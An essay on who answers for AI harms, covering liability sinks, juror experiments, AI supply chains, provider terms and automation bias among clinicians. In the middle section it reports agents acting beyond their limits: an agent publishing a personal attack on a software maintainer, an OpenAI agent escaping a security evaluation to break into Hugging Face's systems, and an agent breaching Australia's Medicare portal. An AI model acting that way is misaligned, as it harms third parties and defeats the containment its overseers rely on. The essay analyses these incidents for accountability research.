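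In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American crash investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

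Criminal responsibility therefore fell only on the driver. But the investigators also found that her phone had distracted her and that she could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road, so she had more control than the label suggests. The case is good evidence that the driver gets blamed, but weaker evidence that she was the wrong person to blame. However, the investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

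Accident researchers have long objected to explanations that blame only the operator. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall that the American car industry blamed crashes on reckless drivers until Ralph Nader argued in 1965 that carmakers shared the responsibility. They point out that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, and that investigators should usually assume the people involved made the best judgement they could with the information they had. They worry that the AI industry is repeating the car industry's mistake by leaving users to watch for failures that designers could have prevented.

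Devitt (2022) expects the same thing in war. Drawing on the political scientist Neta Crawford, she notes that armies tend to blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples". Devitt adds "cooked" apples, good soldiers whose commanders place them among AI systems that nudge or coerce them into accepting an algorithm's assessment. If civilians die as a result, she thinks society will probably punish the operators, while the people who built and deployed the systems may escape punishment.

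### Liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues explain how ordinary negligence law could produce a similar result in British hospitals. Suppose an AI system recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. The clinician can accept the recommendation or make her own decision. She may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment. If the patient comes to harm, she may have to answer for the recommendation of a system she could neither inspect nor improve. Lawton and colleagues call her a "liability sink", by analogy with a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat out of a machine.

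The patient's lawyer has practical reasons to pursue the clinician first. To sue the software company, the lawyer would have to find and prove a defect in an opaque product, which takes expensive experts, and British product liability law fits software badly. A claim that the clinician was careless needs less evidence, and the hospital, which can pay, is liable for the negligence of its staff. Under this rule, called vicarious liability, the patient must normally prove that the clinician was at fault, even if the hospital pays all the damages. The patient could instead sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training, but Lawton and colleagues think negligence law still concentrates on individuals.

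Smith and colleagues argue that a lawsuit can harm a clinician personally and professionally even when the hospital pays the judgment. They add that a vendor that expects never to pay for its system's errors has less reason to prevent them. Lawton and colleagues point to research on "second victims", clinicians who develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress after an incident that harmed a patient. Learning from the mistake can help them recover, but they can learn less from an error that nobody can explain.

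Lawton and colleagues derive the liability sink from the structure of the law and don't cite a court decision that held a clinician liable for following an AI system. They also have a stake in the question, since Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, describes himself in his declaration of interests as "a potential liability sink". Still, their account explains how blame could reach the nearest human without anyone intending it, which the crash cases leave open. The patient wants compensation, her lawyer chooses the easiest claim, and the court applies the usual test to the defendant in front of it.

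They also suggest a system that would instead predict what each treatment might do for the patient and leave the recommendation to the clinician. She might still be liable for a bad decision, but the decision would be much more clearly her own.

### How jurors judge a doctor who uses AI

If the nearest human absorbs the blame for a machine's errors, we would expect people to judge a doctor harshly for following bad AI advice. Tobia and colleagues tested this in March 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, chosen to be nationally representative. They analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks and a few others.

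Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a physician treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The physician either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher score meant less liability. Arranged by the dose that the patient received, the average ratings were:

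| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

For either dose, the physician scored 1.22 points higher if the AI system had recommended it. Giving the standard dose raised the score by less, 0.68 points. When the system recommended the nonstandard dose, a physician who gave the standard one scored lower than a physician who followed the recommendation.

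These results contradict the crumple-zone thesis in an important respect. Participants judged the physician most leniently in the two versions where she followed bad advice from the AI system. Under that thesis, she should have absorbed the blame for the machine in these cases, but the machine's recommendation partly excused her.

Participants judged only the physician, however, so the experiment can't show whether they would have shifted blame to the hospital or the vendor, or simply blamed everyone less. The experiment also had no version without AI, so it doesn't show whether introducing the system raises or lowers a physician's overall risk of liability. Participants read a short story and answered alone, whereas a real jury would hear from experts on both sides and deliberate together.

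In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. The AI was right in these cases, so the jurors were judging the radiologist more harshly for her own error, not blaming her for the AI's.

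The two experiments suggest that people judge a professional by whether she agreed with the machine. That could weaken the review that is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. A doctor who overrides the system and is wrong can expect harsh treatment, while one who goes along with it has some protection. Tobia and colleagues say that when a doctor is confident the advice is wrong, the danger to the patient should outweigh the legal incentive to follow it. The choice is harder for a doctor who is only fairly sure the advice is wrong.

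### What clinicians expect

Clinicians seem to expect little protection from blame when they delegate work to AI. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 about agents that might arrange referrals, write documentation or organise a patient's discharge. Both groups expected to remain responsible for the tasks they handed over. One physician said, "If something goes wrong, in the end it's still me who is responsible." A nurse expected patients to bring their complaints to the staff, since they were hardly going to talk to the AI.

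The physicians talked more about answering for bad outcomes, while the nurses talked more about having to notice problems and step in. Several participants thought checking the agent's work would use up some of the time it saved. One nurse worried that she would never quite finish work, because the system would still be running after she went home.

The interviews record participants' expectations, mostly about systems they had not used. The participants were also volunteers, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to come forward. The expectations still matter, because a nurse who believes she'll answer for an agent's mistakes may check its work carefully or refuse to use it, whatever a court would decide.

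Researchers who study AI in medicine often assume that accountability stays with people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies of clinicians working with AI. Of these, 27 mentioned accountability, and 13 held that the clinician remains responsible. Some justified this by the current limits of AI, which implies that the answer might change as the systems improve. Two noted that vendors, developers and hospital workflow designers increasingly influence decisions that clinicians still answer for, which Strong and colleagues call a "responsibility-control mismatch".

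Thirteen papers is a modest number, and they offer only an opinion about who should be accountable. Strong and colleagues found that studies often discussed accountability but rarely tested it. The thirteen papers may agree only because leaving the doctor in charge seems natural.

### Blaming the system

Organisations can also shift blame onto the software. Nguyen and colleagues describe "accountability sinks", systems such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm that absorb blame and obscure who is responsible. An organisation can exploit this by presenting its AI system as objective and free of human influence. It can also use disclaimers and terms of service to pass responsibility to its customers.

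Their evidence comes from 15 academic papers and the 27 interviews. They marked 33 passages about deflecting blame in these ways, 20 in the papers and 13 in the interviews. They found only six about what they call nominal responsibility, in which a person is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. This is close to the caseworker's position. The counts reflect what scholars and practitioners talk about, so we can't infer from them how often either problem occurs. Still, the interviews provide much less evidence of the caseworker's problem than the theory might lead one to expect.

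Nguyen and colleagues also applied their ideas to a case with no obvious person to blame. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents, submitted code to a popular software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-looking identity and its own blog, and the person who ran it remained unidentified for more than a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

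They tested the case against their list of 20 conditions that make accountability impossible, and found that 17 applied. But they mean impossible only under the current arrangement. A rule requiring people to register the agents they run could have given the maintainer someone to hold accountable on the first day.

Like a hidden operator, the phrase "went rogue" can obscure who is responsible, because it makes a company's decisions sound like a machine's misbehaviour. DeBardeleben objects to its use for an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent carried out roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each one. But OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced hacking, had weakened its tendency to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. On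 the evidence available to DeBardeleben, the agent was still pursuing the goal it had been given.

Blaming the caseworker and blaming the software can both protect the people who chose the system and decided how to use it. Which is easier for an organisation may depend on whether a person signed the decision. As long as the caseworker signs each suspension, the benefits office can say that she had the final decision. If an agent suspended payments by itself, the office would have no signature to point to and would be more tempted to blame the agent.

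Accountability can reach the developer of an AI system. In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI had to answer to a parliamentary inquiry. The company was far removed from the people the portal served, but much closer to the decisions about what the agent could do. A parliamentary inquiry can demand explanations and publish criticism, though anyone seeking compensation would normally have to go elsewhere.

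## How supply chains separate knowledge from accountability

Once it was clear that an OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare portal, the Australian inquiry knew which company to question. A tribunal hearing a complaint about a suspended rent payment has to trace the decision through several parties. The caseworker who signed it works for an office, the office has a contract with a software vendor, and the vendor's product runs on a model from a developer that the claimant and the caseworker may never have heard of. Each party in this chain knows more about the software than the one before it, but less about the claimant.

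### How the chain works

Software companies used to assemble their products, sometimes using other people's code, and ship them finished. Cobbe and colleagues describe how companies now rent many components as services that run on the supplier's computers. When the fraud product compares a bank statement with a tenancy agreement, it may send both to the developer's servers and get back an answer, without the vendor ever holding a copy of the model. Cobbe and colleagues call this an algorithmic supply chain, in which several organisations contribute to the production, deployment and use of an AI system, and the data flowing between them links their contributions. They identify four features of such chains that make accountability difficult.

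The companies depend on each other, though they may not know of each other or have decided to work together. The dependence is usually lopsided. The vendor may have no product without the developer, while the developer has many other customers, so the developer can largely dictate terms. Faults also spread down the chain. If a face recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, so will every application built on it. The companies further down may notice only when something odd happens, and may then struggle to find the source.

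The chain also keeps changing, sometimes from one request to the next. One company's service might detect a face in a video, which triggers a second company's service to identify the person and a third's to raise an alert. If there is no face, the other two services are not used. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. Suppliers also update their models and withdraw services. A caseworker could sign one suspension on Monday and a similar one on Friday without knowing that a different model had flagged the second case.

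Some suppliers operate across several markets and stages of production. The same company may sell storage, databases, office software and AI models, and so appear at several points in one supply chain. It may also own the data centres, train the models and run the service through which customers use them. This allows it to improve its models with data from its customers' applications, so a vendor can be both the developer's customer and a source of its data.

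Finally, chains are consolidating around a few companies, which in 2023 were mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A vendor that avoids their AI models may still rent their servers. In the online law journal Jotwell, a review of the paper points out that the other features make it hard to tell who caused a result, whereas consolidation could leave some companies "too big to fail" even when everyone knows they caused it.

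### How concentrated the chains are

Cobbe and colleagues argue mostly from how the industry is organised. Cen and colleagues have since tried to measure that organisation. They searched month by month for news stories, press releases and company blogs about 36 large model providers, then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom. The dataset draws on more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026.

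In Cen and colleagues' main analysis of concentration, which covers 3,677 companies, the best-connected 10% hold 80.0% of the documented ties. The share is higher for ties involving AI models (84.6%) and computing power and hardware (85.5%), and lower for data (71.1%). Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most connections overall, followed by Amazon, so the list of dominant companies has grown since 2023. When Cen and colleagues rank organisations by who supplies whom, American federal agencies rank near the bottom, and a benefits office probably would too.

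The figures count documented ties, so a small partnership that made the news can count as much as a contract worth billions. The search started from 36 model providers, which makes them look central, and the data leave out private contracts. The extraction seems fairly reliable, since a manual check of 50 relationships fully confirmed 45, and four of the other five had sources that could not be checked.

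Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The share held by the top 10% has risen over the whole period, but so has the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same overall score. A rise in that number means that ties are spreading out.

### What each party can see

Usually nobody controls the whole of a chain like this. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want accountability to depend on what each company does. A firm that only stores the office's files has done nothing to cause a wrong flag. The developer and the vendor may both have contributed to it, and punishing the wrong one would not fix the cause.

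Legal labels can hide who does what. Under European data protection law, a controller decides why and how to process personal data and carries most of the duties, while a processor acts on the controller's instructions. AI providers typically describe themselves as processors in their service agreements. A small vendor may then formally be instructing one of the largest companies in the world, on terms the large company wrote. The EU's Court of Justice looks at the facts rather than the contract, but someone first has to bring a case or a regulator has to investigate.

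A forum that looks past the labels still has to find the companies involved. Each actor has an accountability horizon, the point beyond which it cannot see who else contributes or how. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those firms deal with. The benefits office knows its vendor and may know the developer's name, but it is very unlikely to know who labelled the model's training data. The developer, in turn, may see the vendor as one account among thousands and have no idea that a benefits office is involved.

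Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is divided along such a chain. Developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them. The firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable, though they work closest to where harm occurs. The organisation using the result best understands what a failure would mean, but it may know nothing of weaknesses that others found further up. In the benefits office, the division might look like this:

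| | Knows | Controls | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model and where the model failed in tests | The model, its updates and the terms of access | Whatever its contract with the vendor does not disclaim |
| Vendor | What the product treats as a sign of fraud | The choice of model, the signs of fraud and the threshold for a flag | Whatever its contract with the office does not disclaim |
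| Office | Its claimants, its caseload and what losing a payment does to them | Whether to use the product, and how much time each flag gets | The suspension, before a tribunal, a court or the legislature |
| Caseworker | What she can find in the file in 12 minutes | Whether to sign | Her signature, before her manager or a tribunal |

The table leaves out duties that statutes may place on the developer and vendor. Apart from those duties, accountability to the claimant falls on the parties in the bottom two rows, while those in the top two have most of the knowledge of how the software fails.

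The horizon causes problems well before anything goes wrong. The developer makes basic choices about what the model should do without knowing about benefits, while the benefits office, which knows a great deal about them, has no say. Assessing risk also requires knowing both how a system was made and what people will use it for. Often no single organisation knows enough about both, so Cobbe and colleagues call effective risk management "difficult if not impossible".

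That seems too strong for the benefits office. It could run the product on last year's claims, have experienced staff properly investigate a sample of the flags, and count the mistakes, all without knowing how the model was trained. The hospital that piloted five radiology tools learned a lot in a similar way. However, the office would learn only how often the product was wrong, not why, and the result might stop being valid when the developer next updated the model.

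The horizon could be pushed back in part. Cobbe and colleagues mention "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out, from which a developer would at least learn what its customers are doing. They also cite a European ruling that people have a right to know who received their personal data. But if the office doesn't know who the recipients are, it can give the claimant a list of categories of recipient instead.

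### Why warnings do not arrive

The organisation at the end of the chain is supposed to manage risks that other companies built into the system, but Reed and colleagues give three reasons why it may not know about those risks.

Confidentiality is one way supply chains separate knowledge from accountability. A supplier knows about a risk but doesn't pass it on, most likely for commercial reasons. For example, a vendor might know that its product flags people who share an address with a relative, but not disclose it.

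A supplier may also be unaware of the risk it has created. Suppose the developer updates its model and the new version is slightly worse at reading handwritten dates. If the developer never tested the new version on handwritten tenancy agreements, it won't know to warn anyone.

A risk may also arise only when the parts are combined. Suppose the developer's model reads the address on a scanned document correctly 97% of the time, as the developer claims. The vendor tested its product on claims with one scanned document each and found that misreadings caused a false mismatch in about 3% of them, which it thought tolerable. The benefits office asks every claimant for three documents. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one misreading per claim is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%. In a week of 1,000 claims, about 87 would show a false mismatch, compared with 30 if each claim had one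 document. The developer and the vendor each described their own part accurately, and the extra errors appeared only because the office asked for more documents than the vendor had tested.

These cases differ a lot in who deserves blame. In the first, the vendor is plainly at fault for withholding what it knew, and disclosure would solve the problem. When nobody has noticed a risk, there is nothing to disclose, so blame depends on whether the supplier should have looked for it. The combined risk comes closest to a responsibility gap, since each company may have tested its own part with reasonable care. Even then, the office might have found the problem by testing the whole system on its own claims, and the vendor could have asked how many documents a claim usually contains.

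Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole regulatory burden on any one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would keep the regulated organisation primarily responsible but bring its suppliers into the analysis. Microsoft helped fund their research and also supports the group that two of the Cobbe paper's three authors belong to. Since the proposals in both papers would require more of companies like Microsoft, the funding gives little reason to doubt either paper.

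### Whose problem it is

Knowledge can also fail to be passed on because nobody thinks it is their job to look for it. Guidelines on responsible AI ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities about how they do this when a system is made of many modules handled by many people. The engineers often did not see the guidelines' questions as theirs to answer.

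Someone who maintains a program for reading scanned text may not know that it will end up in a fraud product, or how that product will affect a family's rent. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder explains that engineers might not know how others collected the data they rely on, or how people will use what they build. But he and Nafus also found that supply chains lead people to disavow accountability for the questions that require looking up or down the chain. An engineer who says "I can't know that" may be right, but an engineer who could have found out by asking a customer can give the same answer.

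Companies can also disavow accountability for work they outsource. Widder compares OpenAI with Nike. OpenAI disavowed accountability for the low pay and poor conditions of workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT, and Nike at first did the same for the sweatshops that made its shoes. Both pointed out that a subcontractor employed the workers. Nike later accepted more responsibility for its suppliers under public pressure, so outsourcing doesn't have to end a company's accountability.

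Interviews with 27 engineers can't show how common the attitude is. An engineer who thinks these questions are somebody else's job may also be right, if the company leaves them to a separate safety or legal team. Still, other evidence suggests that people in the industry recognise the problem. In the papers and interviews they analysed, Nguyen and colleagues marked 48 passages about accountability gaps between organisations, compared with the six about nominal responsibility. Half of the 48 came from the interviews.

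*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment. AI supply chains have few standards of practice and little robust record-keeping, so it is hard to trace a failure to its source or find the party able to fix it. Each company can then plausibly blame another, though this does not always work. The American communications regulator fined a phone company, Lingo Telecom, $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The regulator could penalise the company for carrying the calls without settling who was to blame for everything else.

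### Who carries the risk

Nissenbaum observed in the 1990s that software companies claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Cobbe and colleagues argue that renting software out has strengthened the companies' position. A company had limited control over a program after selling it on a disk, but one that runs the program as a service can alter it, restrict its use or cut a customer off. The company typically reserves the right to do all this in its terms, while disclaiming accountability for whatever results from the customer's use.

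To check how common such terms are, Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, collected the terms of 86 widely available products in the first five months of 2025. 84.9% gave the provider a licence to whatever the user submitted. Virtually all allowed the provider to demand compensation from a user who broke a promise about copyright, even unwittingly, and ordinary users got no such protection in return. A substantial majority disclaimed warranties, capped damages and tried to exclude negligence claims against the provider. The overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time. Newman and Sawicki borrow Elish's idea to say that users become "copyright crumple zones".

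Some results were better than expected. For example, 51% of the products required users to take disputes to private arbitration, compared with 66% in an earlier study of online terms across other industries.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) looks at the wording for tools that help people write software:

| Company | Who bears the risk under its terms |
|---|---|
| Replit | The user compensates Replit for any loss that results from the user's use of the platform |
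| Cursor | The user defends and compensates the company against claims over unauthorised use, legal violations or submitted content |
| JetBrains | The user defends and compensates the company against claims over the user's inputs and the AI's outputs |
| Anthropic | The company's total liability is capped at the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI | The company protects business customers against some claims over outputs, unless they disabled, ignored or did not use relevant citation, filtering or safety features |

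OpenAI's terms are the most generous here, but the exception could matter a lot in practice. If a reviewer never opens the citations, her employer might lose its protection, even if she skipped them because her employer gave her only 12 minutes.

The mismatch between knowledge and accountability is especially clear in consumer terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, 2026) analysed six generative AI services from the position of an EU consumer. All six disclaimed any assurance about quality, availability or appropriateness, whether or not the user paid. They also made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, although users had no information about how the model worked and no control over it.

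A benefits office would normally negotiate a contract for a fraud product rather than accept these terms, and a large public body may get a much better deal than a person signing up for a chatbot. Newman and Sawicki left out business products that rely on private contracts and cloud services of the kind a vendor might build on. Their findings therefore provide little evidence about the office's contract, though the vendor may well have had to accept its supplier's standard terms, as small customers of AI services usually do.

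These terms also don't bind the claimant, who never agreed to them and can still complain to the office. But they do affect who ends up paying. Suppose the office owes £60,000 to honest claimants because of a fault in the developer's model. The vendor's contract caps its liability at £40,000, and the developer's contract with the vendor caps liability at the £5,000 that the vendor paid in fees. If the vendor and developer each pay up to their caps, the office loses £20,000, the vendor £35,000 and the developer £5,000. The developer, which is best placed to fix the model, would then have the least financial reason to do it.

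Courts may refuse to enforce some of these terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025) find compelling reasons to think that many of AI companies' restrictions on how people use their models are unenforceable, and they warn policymakers not to take such terms at face value before a court has tested them. Their argument concerns restrictions on use, so it doesn't automatically extend to caps and disclaimers. Even an invalid term can protect a company if it discourages people from making a claim, which is why Newman and Sawicki suggest penalties for companies that rely heavily on one-sided terms.

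### When another company keeps the records

Agents may add another link to the supply chain. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) considers what happens when a general-purpose AI system, called an orchestrator, takes a user's request, decides which other companies' tools to call, and assembles the results. Some specialised vendors are responding by "going headless", which means giving up their own user interfaces and letting the orchestrator call their software in the background.

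The caseworker in the benefits office might stop opening the fraud product herself and instead ask a general assistant to go through the week's claims. The assistant would call the product, summarise the evidence and record her approval. She, the office and the vendor would be as accountable as before. But the record of what she saw, what the assistant left out and when she approved the suspension might belong to the company that runs the assistant. If the tribunal asked her to justify a decision, she would need that company's help to answer.

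Hydari and Muzaffar call evidence trails, review procedures and sign-off records "accountability assets" because they make it possible to defend an AI system's output afterwards. An orchestrator makes these records more important and harder to keep. It can handle the same request differently each time, so a useful record has to include the tools it called and the choices it made, as well as the final result.

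The office can lose control of its rules in the same way. Suppose a supervisor tells the assistant to put claims from people who moved recently at the top of the list. In the office's old system, such a rule would have had an owner and a date, and somebody might have tested it. Now it is a sentence in a chat window, and the office is still responsible for the decisions it influences. Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated work of finding, testing and reconciling such rules "rule debt".

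The paper offers a theory, with illustrations rather than data. It predicts that a company will keep its records where checking an output is expensive or where responsibility is hard to pass on by contract. Both are true of benefit suspensions, so a sensible office would insist on keeping its own evidence and sign-off. An AI assistant might keep fuller records than a busy caseworker would, but they only help if the office can get at them when it has to explain its decisions.

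### Aircraft and medicines

Long supply chains are common outside AI. An airliner contains parts from a huge number of companies, and a drug company may buy its active ingredients from a factory on another continent. No pilot or pharmacist understands everything in the chain, yet flying is very safe and most people take their medicine without worrying about who made it. So specialisation alone can't be what separates knowledge from accountability.

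The aviation and pharmaceutical industries have built ways to connect knowledge with accountability. Before an airliner can carry passengers, a regulator certifies the design of the whole aircraft. One company holds that certificate and must keep dealing with safety problems in the design, including those that begin in a supplier's part. Safety-critical parts come with documents showing where they came from. Airlines must report serious defects, and regulators can order every operator of an aircraft to fix the same fault. Similarly, a licence holder answers for a finished medicine, each batch has a number, and companies must collect reports of side effects.

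In 2018, European regulators found a probable carcinogen in valsartan made by the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai and used in common blood pressure medicines. A 2012 change in the manufacturing process had probably created the impurity, and nobody had been testing for it. As in the second of Reed and colleagues' cases, the supplier itself did not know about the risk. But drug companies keep records of where their ingredients come from, so regulators could identify the affected medicines and recall them.

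Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity, redundancies and conventional practices of other supply chains. An aircraft manufacturer can specify what a valve must do and test each valve against the specification. Engineers also assemble AI systems from modules, but nobody can write a complete specification for a language model's answers, and replacing one model with another may change the behaviour of everything built on it. Unlike an airliner, which has more than one engine, the vendor's product often has no backup and may stop working properly if the developer withdraws its model.

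The contrast is weaker where AI falls under existing safety regulation. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for a particular use, and a doctor who suspects a fault knows which manufacturer to contact. The benefits office has no comparable arrangement for its fraud product unless a law or its contract provides one. If the office had no record of which model version produced each flag, it could not work out which claimants to contact after discovering a fault.

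In aviation, warnings do not always reach the people who need them. Airbus had known for years about problems with the type of airspeed sensor used on Flight 447, according to the Associated Press, but the pilots had not been trained to handle such a failure at high altitude.

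## How well people can check what AI systems produce

If a supplier's warning never arrives, the reviewer is the last person who might catch the error. Many governments rely on reviewers to do so. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from the research available then that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies let agencies defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. Researchers have since run randomised trials in which doctors work with language models, and these provide better evidence about when a check works.

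### What a real check requires

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) starts from four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. An overseer is effective only if she has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise a risk, is in control of herself (not exhausted, for example), and wants to do the job properly.

To check the fraud product's output, the caseworker in the benefits office needs evidence from another source, time to look at it, and the skill to interpret it. She also needs the authority to reject the output without being penalized, and some way of finding out later whether she was right. If one of these is missing, the others may not help, since bank records are no use to someone who has no time to read them.

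Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants knew the subject, had a sample solution and were free to disagree with the grades. But they had only 20 minutes for two sets of 41 answers, which is less than 15 seconds for each answer, compared with the caseworker's 12 minutes for each flag. They often still went through the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better software, so they provide little evidence of how many errors people catch, but they do show how quickly careful checking becomes impractical.

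### Evidence that the system supplies

AI systems can now cite their sources, which might be an easy way to give people independent evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers a medical question. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

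The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer in the cited sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one source supported it.

The numbers are small, and the physicians decided for themselves which citations were supportive, so the cases with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the physicians did roughly what we would want a careful reviewer to do. They formed a view, read the sources and compared the two, but CORA had picked the sources as well as the answer. The caseworker is in the same position if she reads only the documents that the fraud product attached to its flag.

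Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation. In a medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that the least experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The most experienced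 did much better but still rated fewer than half correctly, with their share falling from 82.3% to 45.5%.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

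Despite their training, the physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 14.0 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the other group, after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Only half of their recommendations contained errors, so the harm in those cases was probably greater than the average across all cases.

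The comparison group had good AI advice, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. An earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals suggests that it is. According to the summary in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

Reviewers can do better with help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave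 physicians evidence from outside the system they were checking, but it also moved part of the checking to other AI models, so the physicians had to decide how far to trust it.

Trials like these include far more errors than a good product makes, because researchers need enough to study. In a randomised trial of an AI system for lung pathology, the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, about 2%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists' diagnoses improved with the system more often than they got worse.

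Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases when working alone, 95% when given correct advice and 20% when given wrong advice. If the advice is wrong 2% of the time, she is right in 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 20%, or 93.5%, of cases. Her error rate falls from 20% to 6.5%, even though she is wrong in 80% of the cases where the system is wrong. Automation bias is therefore weak evidence that AI makes people less safe overall, but much better evidence that a reviewer's approval adds little protection against the system errors that review is meant to catch.

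Doctors at work may also defer less to AI than doctors in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison would not detect a few bad suggestions that physicians accepted.

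### When people make the result worse

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting good advice. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report for their 736 decisions make it possible to work out how often this happened:

| Physician's first answer | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 decisions: 467 kept their answer, 6 changed to a wrong one | 48 decisions: 31 kept their answer, 17 gave it up |
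| Wrong | 171 decisions: 110 changed to the right answer, 61 did not | 44 decisions: all stayed wrong |

The physicians abandoned a correct answer for a wrong recommendation from CORA 17 times, and failed to adopt a correct recommendation 61 times. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who copied its answer every time would have been more accurate than the physicians were (82.6%).

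Other trials with doctors had similar results. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those using conventional resources, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. *AI Consilium* summarises two later trials, one published in 2026, in which AI did improve physicians' performance. Physicians with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in either trial.

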